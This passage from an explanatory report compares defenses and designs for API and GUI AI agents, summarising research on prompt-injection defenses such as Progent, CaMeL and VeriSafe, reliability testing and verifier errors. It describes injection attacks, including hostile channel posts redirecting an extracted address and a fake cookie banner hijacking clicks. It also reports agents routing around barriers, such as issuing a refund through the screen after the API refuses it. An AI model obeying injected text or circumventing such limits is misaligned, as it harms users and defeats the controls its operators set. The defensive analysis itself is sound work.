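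On AgentDojo, Progent reduced the success rate of attacks from 39.9% to 1.0%, with little effect on how many tasks the agent completed. But Progent approved every expansion automatically here, so the proven limit had no effect. The low rate shows that the model usually wrote good rules. When a person reviewed the initial rules and every expansion, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of the updates were expansions, so this review would not take much work. The agent in these tests used GPT-4o. With Claude Sonnet 4, a later model, only 6.8% of the attacks succeeded without Progent.

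*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticizes Progent's guarantees because they depend on correct and complete rules, which people often fail to write. Even good rules can allow some attacks. In the example with Alice's list, the Slack rule fixes the recipient but allows any text, so a hostile email could still distort the summary.

Progent can't yet protect GUI agents. Its developers suggest that future rules might restrict clicks to a region of the screen. Such a rule could keep an agent inside one application, but the agent might still be able to click a Delete button there.

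### Keeping the plan away from hostile text

CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind, prevents the planning model from reading anything an attacker could have written. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works. A privileged model sees the user's request and writes the whole plan as a short program. A quarantined model reads emails and web pages and extracts values from them, but it has no tools. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the plan and makes the tool calls.

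For example, a user might ask the agent to find Bob's email address in a chat channel and send him a message. The plan is to read the channel, have the quarantined model extract the address, and send the message. A hostile post in the channel can't add another step, because the privileged model finished the plan before the interpreter opened the channel. But the post could make the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead of Bob's.

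CaMeL therefore labels each value with where it came from and who may read it, and a rule can use these labels to reject a call. A rule could, for instance, let the agent send messages only to addresses from trusted sources. In this example, that rule would stop the attack, but it would also stop the legitimate message, because Bob's real address comes from the channel too.

CaMeL's protection assumes that the user's request, the system's instructions and the output of certain tools are trustworthy, and that somebody has written suitable rules for the values. CaMeL also makes some tasks difficult. For example, the privileged model can't plan the steps of Alice's to-do list because it has no access to the list. Progent can handle that task, but somebody has to approve the extra permissions.

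A complete plan also lets a program look for problems before the agent acts. Suppose a security team requires approval before anyone disconnects a computer from the network. CaMeL would check this only when the agent tried to disconnect it, perhaps after a long analysis. Nikolaou and colleagues turn the plan into a map of all the paths it could take, and a program called a model checker searches for one that breaks the rule. If it finds one, the privileged model can revise the plan. The map simplifies loops, so the checker may reject some safe plans. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) also warns that the plans are written in a form of Python, whose features make such analysis difficult and prevent strong guarantees about where information goes.

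### The same separation with clicks

A GUI agent normally looks at the screen before every action, so its planning model reads whatever an attacker has put there. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard et al., 2026) adapts CaMeL by having the planning model write branches in advance for everything that might appear, such as a cookie banner or a login page. A quarantined vision model then looks at the screen to answer the questions in the plan and supply click coordinates.

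This makes the plans much longer than those for function calls:

| Average per plan | Function calls (AgentDojo) | Screen (OSWorld) |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 52 | 213 |
| Tool calls | 4.9 | 41.1 |
| Branches | 3.7 | 39.7 |

The design guarantees that hostile text can't add an action to the plan, but this protects less when the actions are clicks. An attacker can't turn a planned call to a message function into a call that deletes a file. But if the plan includes a click to close a cookie banner, the vision model determines where that click lands. Foerster and colleagues placed a fake cookie banner inside an advertisement, and the agent clicked it and went to a site the attacker chose.

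The researchers tried two defenses, one that compared the screenshot with the page's code and one that asked another model for a second opinion, but some attacks got past each. They left out CaMeL's rules about values, which are of little help here because a pair of coordinates doesn't show what the click will do.

The protected agent is reported to keep up to 57% of a leading model's performance, measured on 109 OSWorld tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed without the protection. The protected agent completed 62 of them in at least one of five attempts, but only 31 (28%) on a single attempt. The 28% figure is more relevant when each attempt could send a real payment, though it may overstate the loss somewhat, because the unprotected agent would probably not have completed all 109 tasks a second time either.

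### Giving a tap a meaning

Lee, Im and colleagues (2025) developed VeriSafe Agent in *Safeguarding Mobile GUI Agent via Logic-based Action Verification*. It checks a GUI agent's taps on a phone before the app acts on them. They put the check first because sent messages and some payments can't be undone.

A language model first translates the user's instruction into logical rules. For "Reserve restaurant R before 7 PM", the main rule is roughly:

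restaurant = R ∧ date = today ∧ time < 19:00 ∧ available → reserve

The app's developer adds code that reports what a tap is about to change. If the agent is about to reserve a table for 8 pm and that is the wrong time, the checker can block the tap and tell the agent why. The tap is easier to check because the developer has, in effect, given it a name and parameters much like those of a function call, which is part of the work of building an API.

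The logical check always gives the same answer for the same rule and the same reported change, but the language model may mistranslate the instruction, and the developer may leave out something important. The strict check also applies only to actions that the agent itself marks as critical. For any other action, the checker gives a warning, which the agent can override by repeating the tap. An agent that fails to mark a payment as critical could therefore make the wrong payment despite the warning.

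Lee and colleagues tested the checker on 300 instructions in 18 apps, after changing half of the instructions so that they no longer matched the recorded actions. The best version wrongly flagged four of the 150 correct runs and missed one of the 150 mismatches. On 25 harder tasks, a GPT-4o agent completed 10 without the checker and 19 or 23 with it, depending on the version. Reaching 23 required a stored list of the conditions likely to matter for each task.

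The researchers had no access to the source code of the commercial apps, so they described the screens and their changes by hand. The test therefore doesn't show how well ordinary developers would do this work. The mismatches also weren't attacks, so the results can't be compared with Progent's.

### How many clean runs are enough?

None of these protections guarantees that the agent will succeed. Only test runs can provide evidence of its success rate, and it takes many runs to support a claim that the rate is high.

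Suppose that an agent succeeds with probability p on each run and that the runs are independent. The chance of n successes in a row is then pⁿ. To support a success rate of at least 99.9% with 95% confidence, the test needs enough runs that an agent below 99.9% would have at most a 5% chance of a perfect record:

0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,994.2

That means 2,995 runs without a failure. The table shows how long these runs would take one after another, at the average speeds in Reflex's test.

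| Success rate to support | Clean runs needed | Through the screen | Through the API |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 8 hours | 10 minutes |
| 99% | 299 | 83 hours | 1.6 hours |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 834 hours | 16 hours |
| 99.99% | 29,956 | 8,346 hours | 164 hours |

Running many agents at once would save time but not money. At the token prices assumed earlier, 2,995 runs would cost about $4,400 for the GUI agent and $100 for the API agent. A high success rate is therefore much cheaper to demonstrate for the API agent, though this doesn't make it more reliable. The five clean API runs in Reflex's test only support a success rate of at least about 55%.

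An agent has a good chance of passing such a test only if its true success rate is considerably higher than the rate the test supports. An agent with a true success rate of 99.9% has only a 5% chance of completing 2,995 runs without a failure, while one with a rate of 99.99% has a 74% chance. A test that allows one failure needs about 4,740 runs to support the same claim.

Even 99.9% is far below what some industries require. Rabanser and colleagues cite aviation's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, which nobody could confirm with test runs alone.

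### When the result no longer applies

The test runs also have to resemble the work the agent will do. If a developer repeats one shop task 2,995 times, the result supports a claim about that task only. In the repeated OSWorld runs, Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues used pass^k to show that the same agent always succeeded at some tasks and only sometimes at others. To support a claim about a whole job, a developer should draw the test tasks at random from that job. Even then, the agent could fail every time at a rare kind of task.

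A change to the model, the scaffolding or the service can make an earlier reliability result irrelevant. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes that banks tie each reliability claim to a specific setup, including the model version, tools, credentials and environment. Each claim would have an expiry date and a list of changes that void it. The draft also keeps safety limits separate from average performance, so an agent that fails a safety requirement can't make up for it by completing more tasks.

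Such a claim is harder to maintain for a GUI agent, because a website's pages can change without notice. The 834 hours of testing would take about five weeks on one machine, and the site might change in that time. An API developer can watch for new versions and schemas, but a function's behavior can change even if its schema doesn't. A monitor's rules don't depend on the model, so they still hold after a model update. They may need revision when the service adds a function, because the function could offer another way to do something they forbid.

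### Mistakes in the scoring

Errors in the verifier make a reliability test less accurate. In the audit mentioned earlier, published in July 2026, Dong, Ma and colleagues found that 23 of 150 failure verdicts (15.3%) from five GUI agent benchmarks were wrong. Two language models reviewed all 150 runs, and two groups of people reviewed 104 of them, including every run on which the models disagreed. The agent had succeeded in 16 of the 23 runs, and the task was broken in the other seven.

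| Benchmark | Failures audited | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 57 | 17.5% |
| WebArena | 23 | 21.7% |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 13.0% |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 21.7% |
| WorkArena | 24 | 0% |

One OSWorld task, for example, involved the battery percentage of a virtual machine that had no battery. WorkArena checks the records and fields in a business application, and all 24 of its verdicts were correct. By the formula above, that can't rule out an error rate of nearly 12%, so it is only limited evidence that such checks are more dependable. The reviewers also disagreed about many runs, so the overall figure is uncertain.

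These errors modestly affect an ordinary benchmark score. If 20% of an agent's runs are marked as failures and the audit's error rates apply, correcting the errors would raise its score from 80% to about 83%. But the errors make a claimed success rate of 99.9% almost impossible to test. If a verifier wrongly fails one successful run in a thousand, even a perfect agent has only a 5% chance of being marked successful on all of 2,995 runs.

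Failures that the verifier misses are more dangerous, because they make the agent look better than it is. If the verifier misses a share m of the failures, 2,995 clean verdicts support a failure rate of at most

0.001 / (1 − m)

A verifier that misses half of all failures reduces the supported success rate from 99.9% to 99.8%, and one that misses 90% reduces it to 99%. The audit didn't include any runs that the benchmarks had scored as successes, so it can't show how often verifiers miss failures. *VeriCUA* (2026) describes an agent that explores the software to judge whether a task was completed. The agent disagreed with the benchmark's label on 81 of 814 recorded runs, but a disagreement alone doesn't show which was wrong.

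### A correct call can be the wrong decision

An agent can pass every check and still make a bad decision. Suppose a customer asks for a $40 refund on a lamp they say arrived broken, and an API agent approves it even though the customer's photo shows a different lamp. The amount is valid and below the shop's limit, the idempotency key prevents a duplicate payment, and a verifier finds the refund in the shop's records. The customer still shouldn't have received the refund, just as they shouldn't have if a GUI agent had clicked "Refund".

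Shi and colleagues say Progent doesn't protect against a similar problem, in which an attacker persuades a shopping agent to prefer one product among several that the user's request allows. A monitor can limit the losses from bad decisions, for example by capping refunds. To prevent these losses entirely, the shop would need rules that identify every refund a customer deserves. With such rules, it wouldn't need the agent's judgment to decide who gets a refund.

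## When is it best to combine the two?

Combining the two is most useful when an API covers part of a job and the agent needs the screen for the rest. In recent tests, strong models completed only slightly more tasks with both interfaces than with the screen alone. A combined agent also has every permission of both interfaces, so for costly or irreversible actions it is safer to let the agent read the screen but make changes only through a restricted function.

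### Functions first, with the screen as a fallback

In the simplest combination, the agent calls an API if a suitable one exists and otherwise uses the screen. Zhang and colleagues cite UFO, a Windows agent that works this way. They also give the example of a bank processing a loan, where the agent first checks the applicant's credit score through an API. The customer database has no suitable API, so the agent then updates it by filling in a form on its web page. If the vendor later adds an API, the developer can switch that step to it and leave the rest unchanged.

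The scaffolding shouldn't switch to the screen after every failed call, because the right response depends on why the call failed:

| Result of the call | Sensible response | Risk of switching to the screen |
|---|---|---|
| No function exists for the job | Use the screen | The account may allow more than the job needs |
| Invalid parameter | Correct the call | The agent may type the same wrong value into a form |
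| Too many calls | Wait | The agent gets around the rate limit |
| Permission denied | Stop, or ask a person | The agent does what the server refused to allow |
| Timeout | Repeat the call with the same idempotency key | The agent may pay twice, because the key doesn't cover a click |

### A function that performs screen actions

A wrapper, such as the GenerateReport function for an old accounting program, combines the two in a fixed way. The agent makes one call and ordinary code clicks through the GUI, so running the model costs about as much as it would for an API call. The code should read the dates back from the form before submitting them. If an expected button or field is missing, it should return an error instead of clicking on whatever is there.

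### A planner that chooses the interface

*CoAct-1* (Song, Dai and colleagues, 2025) divides the work among three agents. An orchestrator looks at the request and a screenshot, chooses the next subtask and gives it to either a programmer or a GUI operator. The programmer writes and runs scripts, while the GUI operator clicks and types. When either finishes, another model summarizes its work, and the orchestrator uses the summary and a new screenshot to choose the next subtask.

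The programmer can run any code, so it is closer to an agent with unrestricted shell access than to an API agent. The orchestrator could work the same way with a fixed set of functions, but the results might differ.

### Functions offered by a web page

WebMCP is a proposed browser feature that lets a website offer functions to an agent visiting its pages. Google Chrome Labs' *WebMCP* demonstrates it with a page for booking consultations:

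1. The page registers a tool called bookSlot, with a schema that requires a date, a time, a name and an email address.
2. The browser passes the tool's description to the user's agent.
3. The agent calls bookSlot with the four values.
4. The page's own code makes the booking.

A site can define WebMCP tools in JavaScript or by adding labels to an existing form (Google, 2026). According to the unofficial guide *WebMCP*, the tools run in the page with the user's session, so the agent doesn't need an API key. An agent has to visit the site to find out whether it has any tools, and Google designed WebMCP mainly for browsers with a person present.

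WebMCP is still experimental. Its specification, the Web Machine Learning Community Group's *WebMCP*, is a draft, not an official web standard. Chromium's *Intent to Experiment* (2026), a notice from the project behind Chrome, describes a trial planned for Chrome versions 149 to 156 and estimates a general release in version 157. As of that notice in May, the developers of the Firefox and Safari engines had not taken a position. Microsoft's *WebMCP* lists November 17, 2026, as the end of the trial in its Edge browser.

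Few agents can use these tools yet. In October 2026, ChatGPT and Codex were the only consumer agents with built-in support, according to Journal du Net's *Comment ouvrir votre site aux agents IA avec WebMCP*. Gemini didn't have it, although Google (2026) had announced in May that Gemini in Chrome would "soon" support the tools.

More sites may offer WebMCP tools because some platforms add them automatically. Shopify, which hosts online shops, has switched them on for all its shops. Search Engine Journal's *Shopify Extends WebMCP Into Checkout For Browser Agents* reports that in September Shopify added tools for reading, updating and completing an order. Shopify recommends a separate server-based MCP service for most agents, and WebMCP only for an agent that is already working in the buyer's browser.

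Shopify also compared WebMCP with ordinary browser automation, using GPT-6 Sol on ten checkout tasks in two test shops:

| | WebMCP | Browser automation |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts | 60 of 60 | 56 of 60 |
| Time per attempt, without page setup | 10.3 s | 27.4 s |

WebMCP also cost 58% less per attempt. The difference of four failures could be due to chance, but the savings in time and cost are large. Shopify tested its own product, and Search Engine Journal notes that one total in the company's post doesn't match the reported number of attempts.

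In *The next steps on the Web and WebMCP*, WebMCP's creator, Nahas, argues that most services have a website but no MCP server, and no reason to build one. Tools in the page would let them serve agents without a separate service. Microsoft's NLWeb, introduced in 2025, has a related aim. It lets a site answer questions in ordinary language, so it is more useful for finding a product than for buying one.

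### How much a second interface helps

Song and colleagues tested CoAct-1 on OSWorld with both workers and with each worker alone. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed.

| Kind of task | Code only | Screen only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office programs | 40.9 | 43.5 | 64.8 |
| Browser, email and video | 16.2 | 58.8 | 66.5 |
| Image editing and programming | 53.1 | 69.4 | 71.8 |
| Operating system | 62.5 | 79.2 | 75.0 |
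| Several applications | 29.6 | 35.7 | 47.9 |
| All | 35.7 | 50.7 | 60.8 |

The combination helped most with office programs. The decline on operating system tasks was one task out of 24. Performance depended heavily on the model the orchestrator used for planning. When the researchers replaced o3 with the smaller o4-mini, the combined system completed only 43.4% of the tasks, fewer than the table shows for the screen alone.

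*OSWorld-MCP* (Jia, Liao et al., 2025) added 158 MCP tools to OSWorld and let agents choose between a tool and a screen action at every step. With a limit of 50 steps, Claude Sonnet 4's completion rate rose from 40.1% to 43.3%, and its average number of steps fell from 24.7 to 20.1. OpenAI's o3 gained much more, from 12.8% to 25.2%.

The tools seem to have helped o3 mainly by making up for its poor use of the screen. In a different scaffolding, where a second model found things on the screen, o3 completed 47.1% of the tasks without the tools and 49.5% with them. The tools may also have suited the tasks unusually well, because Jia and colleagues generated some of the tools from code that had solved OSWorld tasks, though reviewers removed any that were useful for only one task.

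More tools can make an agent's choice harder. Jia and colleagues normally showed the agent only the tools for the current application. With a limit of 15 steps, Gemini 2.5 Pro's completion rate fell from 20.5% to 15.5% when they showed it all 158 tools. But shuffling the order of the usual tools raised the rate to 22.7%, so differences of a few points are weak evidence.

All of these models date from 2025. The *CUA-Universe* study, from September 2026, ran the same 244 OSWorld tasks with the screen alone and with added commands. It left out tasks that involved the operating system or several applications. The last two columns cover only tasks the model completed both ways. A ratio of 2 means the model used twice as many steps or tokens with the screen alone.

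| Model | Completed, screen | Completed, both | Steps per task, screen | Steps per task, both | Step ratio | Token ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 66.8% | 68.0% | 14.7 | 19.0 | 1.55 | 1.58 |
| Seed2.1 Pro | 55.7% | 59.0% | 28.4 | 27.7 | 1.10 | 0.94 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 53.7% | 54.5% | 27.2 | 28.9 | 1.15 | 1.09 |
| EvoCUA-8B | 40.6% | 43.3% | 34.8 | 42.1 | 1.58 | 1.35 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 21.7% | 24.6% | 58.6 | 54.1 | 2.63 | 2.03 |
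| Qwen3.5-9B, trained on both interfaces | 23.4% | 40.2% | 39.6 | 28.6 | 2.35 | 1.79 |

The five models without this training completed only two to eight more tasks with the commands. Some of that gain may have come from the prompt, which gave the task file's location only when commands were available.

The ratios also make the savings look larger than they were. Over all tasks, including failures, three of the six models took more steps with commands, and four used more tokens. The ratios overstate the savings partly because they are averages of the ratios for individual tasks. If one task falls from 20 steps to 10 and another rises from 10 to 20, the ratios are 2 and 0.5. Their average is 1.25, which suggests a saving even though the total number of steps is unchanged.

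The trained model is the exception, with 41 more tasks completed, but its training included the eight applications in the test. A version trained only on other applications completed 27.4% of the tasks with both interfaces, compared with 24.2% for the untrained model in that comparison. Most of the improvement therefore seems to depend on practice with the same applications.

CoAct-1's ten-point gain is larger than any gain by an untrained model in the newer study. CoAct-1's programmer agent could write any script, while the agents in the newer study had a fixed set of commands for each application. The newer study also left out tasks that involve several applications, on which CoAct-1 had gained 12 points from the combination.

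### How often agents choose the function

Jia and colleagues report a "tool invocation rate" of at most 36.3%. This is the share of all tasks that an agent completed while using a tool where one would help and avoiding tools elsewhere, so a low rate doesn't necessarily mean that agents ignored the tools. Claude Sonnet 4 had the 36.3% rate and completed 43.3% of all tasks, so it made the expected choice in about 84% of the tasks it completed. The rate doesn't cover its choices in the tasks it failed.

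*CUA-Universe* measured more directly how agents choose between commands and screen actions, using its own set of 160 tasks meant to require both. GPT-5.5 used commands for 100% of its actions, Seed2.1 Pro for 49%, Kimi K2.5 for 30%, EvoCUA-8B for 3% and the untrained Qwen3.5-9B for none. GPT-5.5 also had the highest score, 0.77 out of 1, which suggests that many of the tasks may not have needed screen actions.

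Advice on which interface to use can help. In another test, the researchers gave Kimi K2.5 a hint for each task about which operations suited commands and which suited the screen. The share of runs with a high score rose from 44% to 51%, and the average cost fell from $0.31 to $0.26. They wrote the hints from a known sequence of operations, which an ordinary user wouldn't have.

### Limits on one interface don't cover the other

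Suppose that a shop's API rejects refunds above $50, but the agent also has a browser logged in to a staff account without that limit. If the API rejects an $80 refund, the agent can open the order page and click "Refund". If W_API is the set of changes the agent can make through the API and W_GUI the set it can make through the screen, the whole agent can make any change in

W = W_API ∪ W_GUI

An agent that has both interfaces can make any change that either one allows. Agents do look for ways around barriers, as GPT-5.6 Sol often did in OpenAI's tests. Telling the agent to use the screen whenever an API call fails makes such workarounds more likely.

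Letting an agent click can also weaken the limits set by WebMCP tools. Shopify's checkout tools don't let an agent change the items in an order, but an agent that can also click may be able to return to the shop and change the cart. Shopify also tells agents to get the buyer's permission before placing the order, but this only works if the agent complies. A bank's security check is a stronger limit because it returns control to the buyer.

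A combined agent is also exposed to hostile text in both tool descriptions and pages. Its two interfaces can get out of sync. If a command changes a file that is open in an application, the window may still show the old version, and clicking Save could overwrite the change. *CUA-Universe* adds code that refreshes the window after such a command.

### Reading from the screen and writing through a function

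A developer can avoid many of these problems by letting the agent use the screen only to read. Suppose that a shop refunds items that arrive broken. It owns its refund system, but customers' messages and photos are in a help desk program without an API, and the courier has only a tracking page. The agent could work like this:

1. It reads the message, photo and tracking page in a browser. Its help desk account can view claims but not change anything.
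2. It calls refund(order = 1182, amount = 40.00, reason = "arrived broken"). The scaffolding adds an idempotency key.
3. The function looks up the order in the shop's own records and checks that the customer paid at least $40 for it. It also applies these two limits:

```
reject if already_refunded(order) + amount > 50
reject if refunded_today() + amount > 500
```

4. If the refund passes, the function records it in the same transaction as the checks, so two simultaneous calls can't both use the last of the day's allowance. If it fails, the claim goes to a person.
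5. The agent reads the stored refund back through a second function and reports the result.

The agent may still accept a photo of the wrong lamp or approve a false claim because of a hostile message. But the shop can lose at most $500 a day this way, whatever appears on the screen. The shop also only has to build functions to make and check changes, even if the agent reads dozens of different pages.

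The limit holds only if the agent has no other way to issue a refund, such as a shell with access to the shop's password. A view-only account is the best protection for the other services, because their servers enforce it. If a service doesn't offer one, the developer can block every browser request except GET, the type meant for reading. This will break searches on some sites, which use other request types for them, and it won't prevent changes on the few sites that change data in response to GET.

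Browsers may eventually enforce such limits themselves. Infobae's *Google prepara nuevas restricciones para frenar a los agentes de IA* (2026) describes a Google proposal, still at the prototype stage, that would let users permit an agent to view a page but not click or type. If the user allows clicks, the browser might not distinguish a "next" button from a delete button, so an agent that must click through several pages would again need a view-only account.

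An agent with read-only access can still leak data. It could put a customer's details into the address of a page it visits, so the developer should restrict the browser to the help desk and the courier's site.

If the refund system has no API, the developer can wrap its refund form in a function. The function should use a separate login that the agent can't reach, and check the order and amount on the form before submitting it.

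### Choosing a design

The first consideration should be how much damage an error could do, because saving a few cents per run can't justify a large loss. After that, the choice depends mostly on API coverage and on whether the job runs often enough to justify building functions. No study has compared all of these designs on the same work, so the table is based on judgment.

| Situation | Design | Reason |
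|---|---|---|
| The developer owns the software, and the job runs often | API agent | The developer can add the missing functions, and each run is cheaper |
| The developer owns the software, but the job runs a few times a year | GUI agent with a limited account | New functions may never repay their cost |
| Another company owns the software, and its API covers the whole job | API agent | A screen would add permissions and probably few completed tasks |
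| An API covers part of the job, and people can cheaply undo mistakes | Functions first, with the screen as a fallback | The agent can finish the job, and the extra permissions do little harm |
| An API covers part of the job, and mistakes are costly or irreversible | Read from the screen, write through a restricted function | The limits on the function cover every change the agent can make |
| No API exists, and the same steps recur many times on a stable screen | Function that performs screen actions | The developer works out the steps once, and the model doesn't have to repeat them |
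| No API exists, and the jobs vary or the screen changes often | GUI agent | It can adapt to a new screen, while a fixed sequence would need repair |
| The API changes often or without notice | API agent that reads back every change | Some API changes cause wrong results without an error message |
| One mistake could cause a large, irreversible loss, and no function can limit it | Agent prepares the work, and a person carries out the last step | A high success rate doesn't prevent the one mistake that matters |
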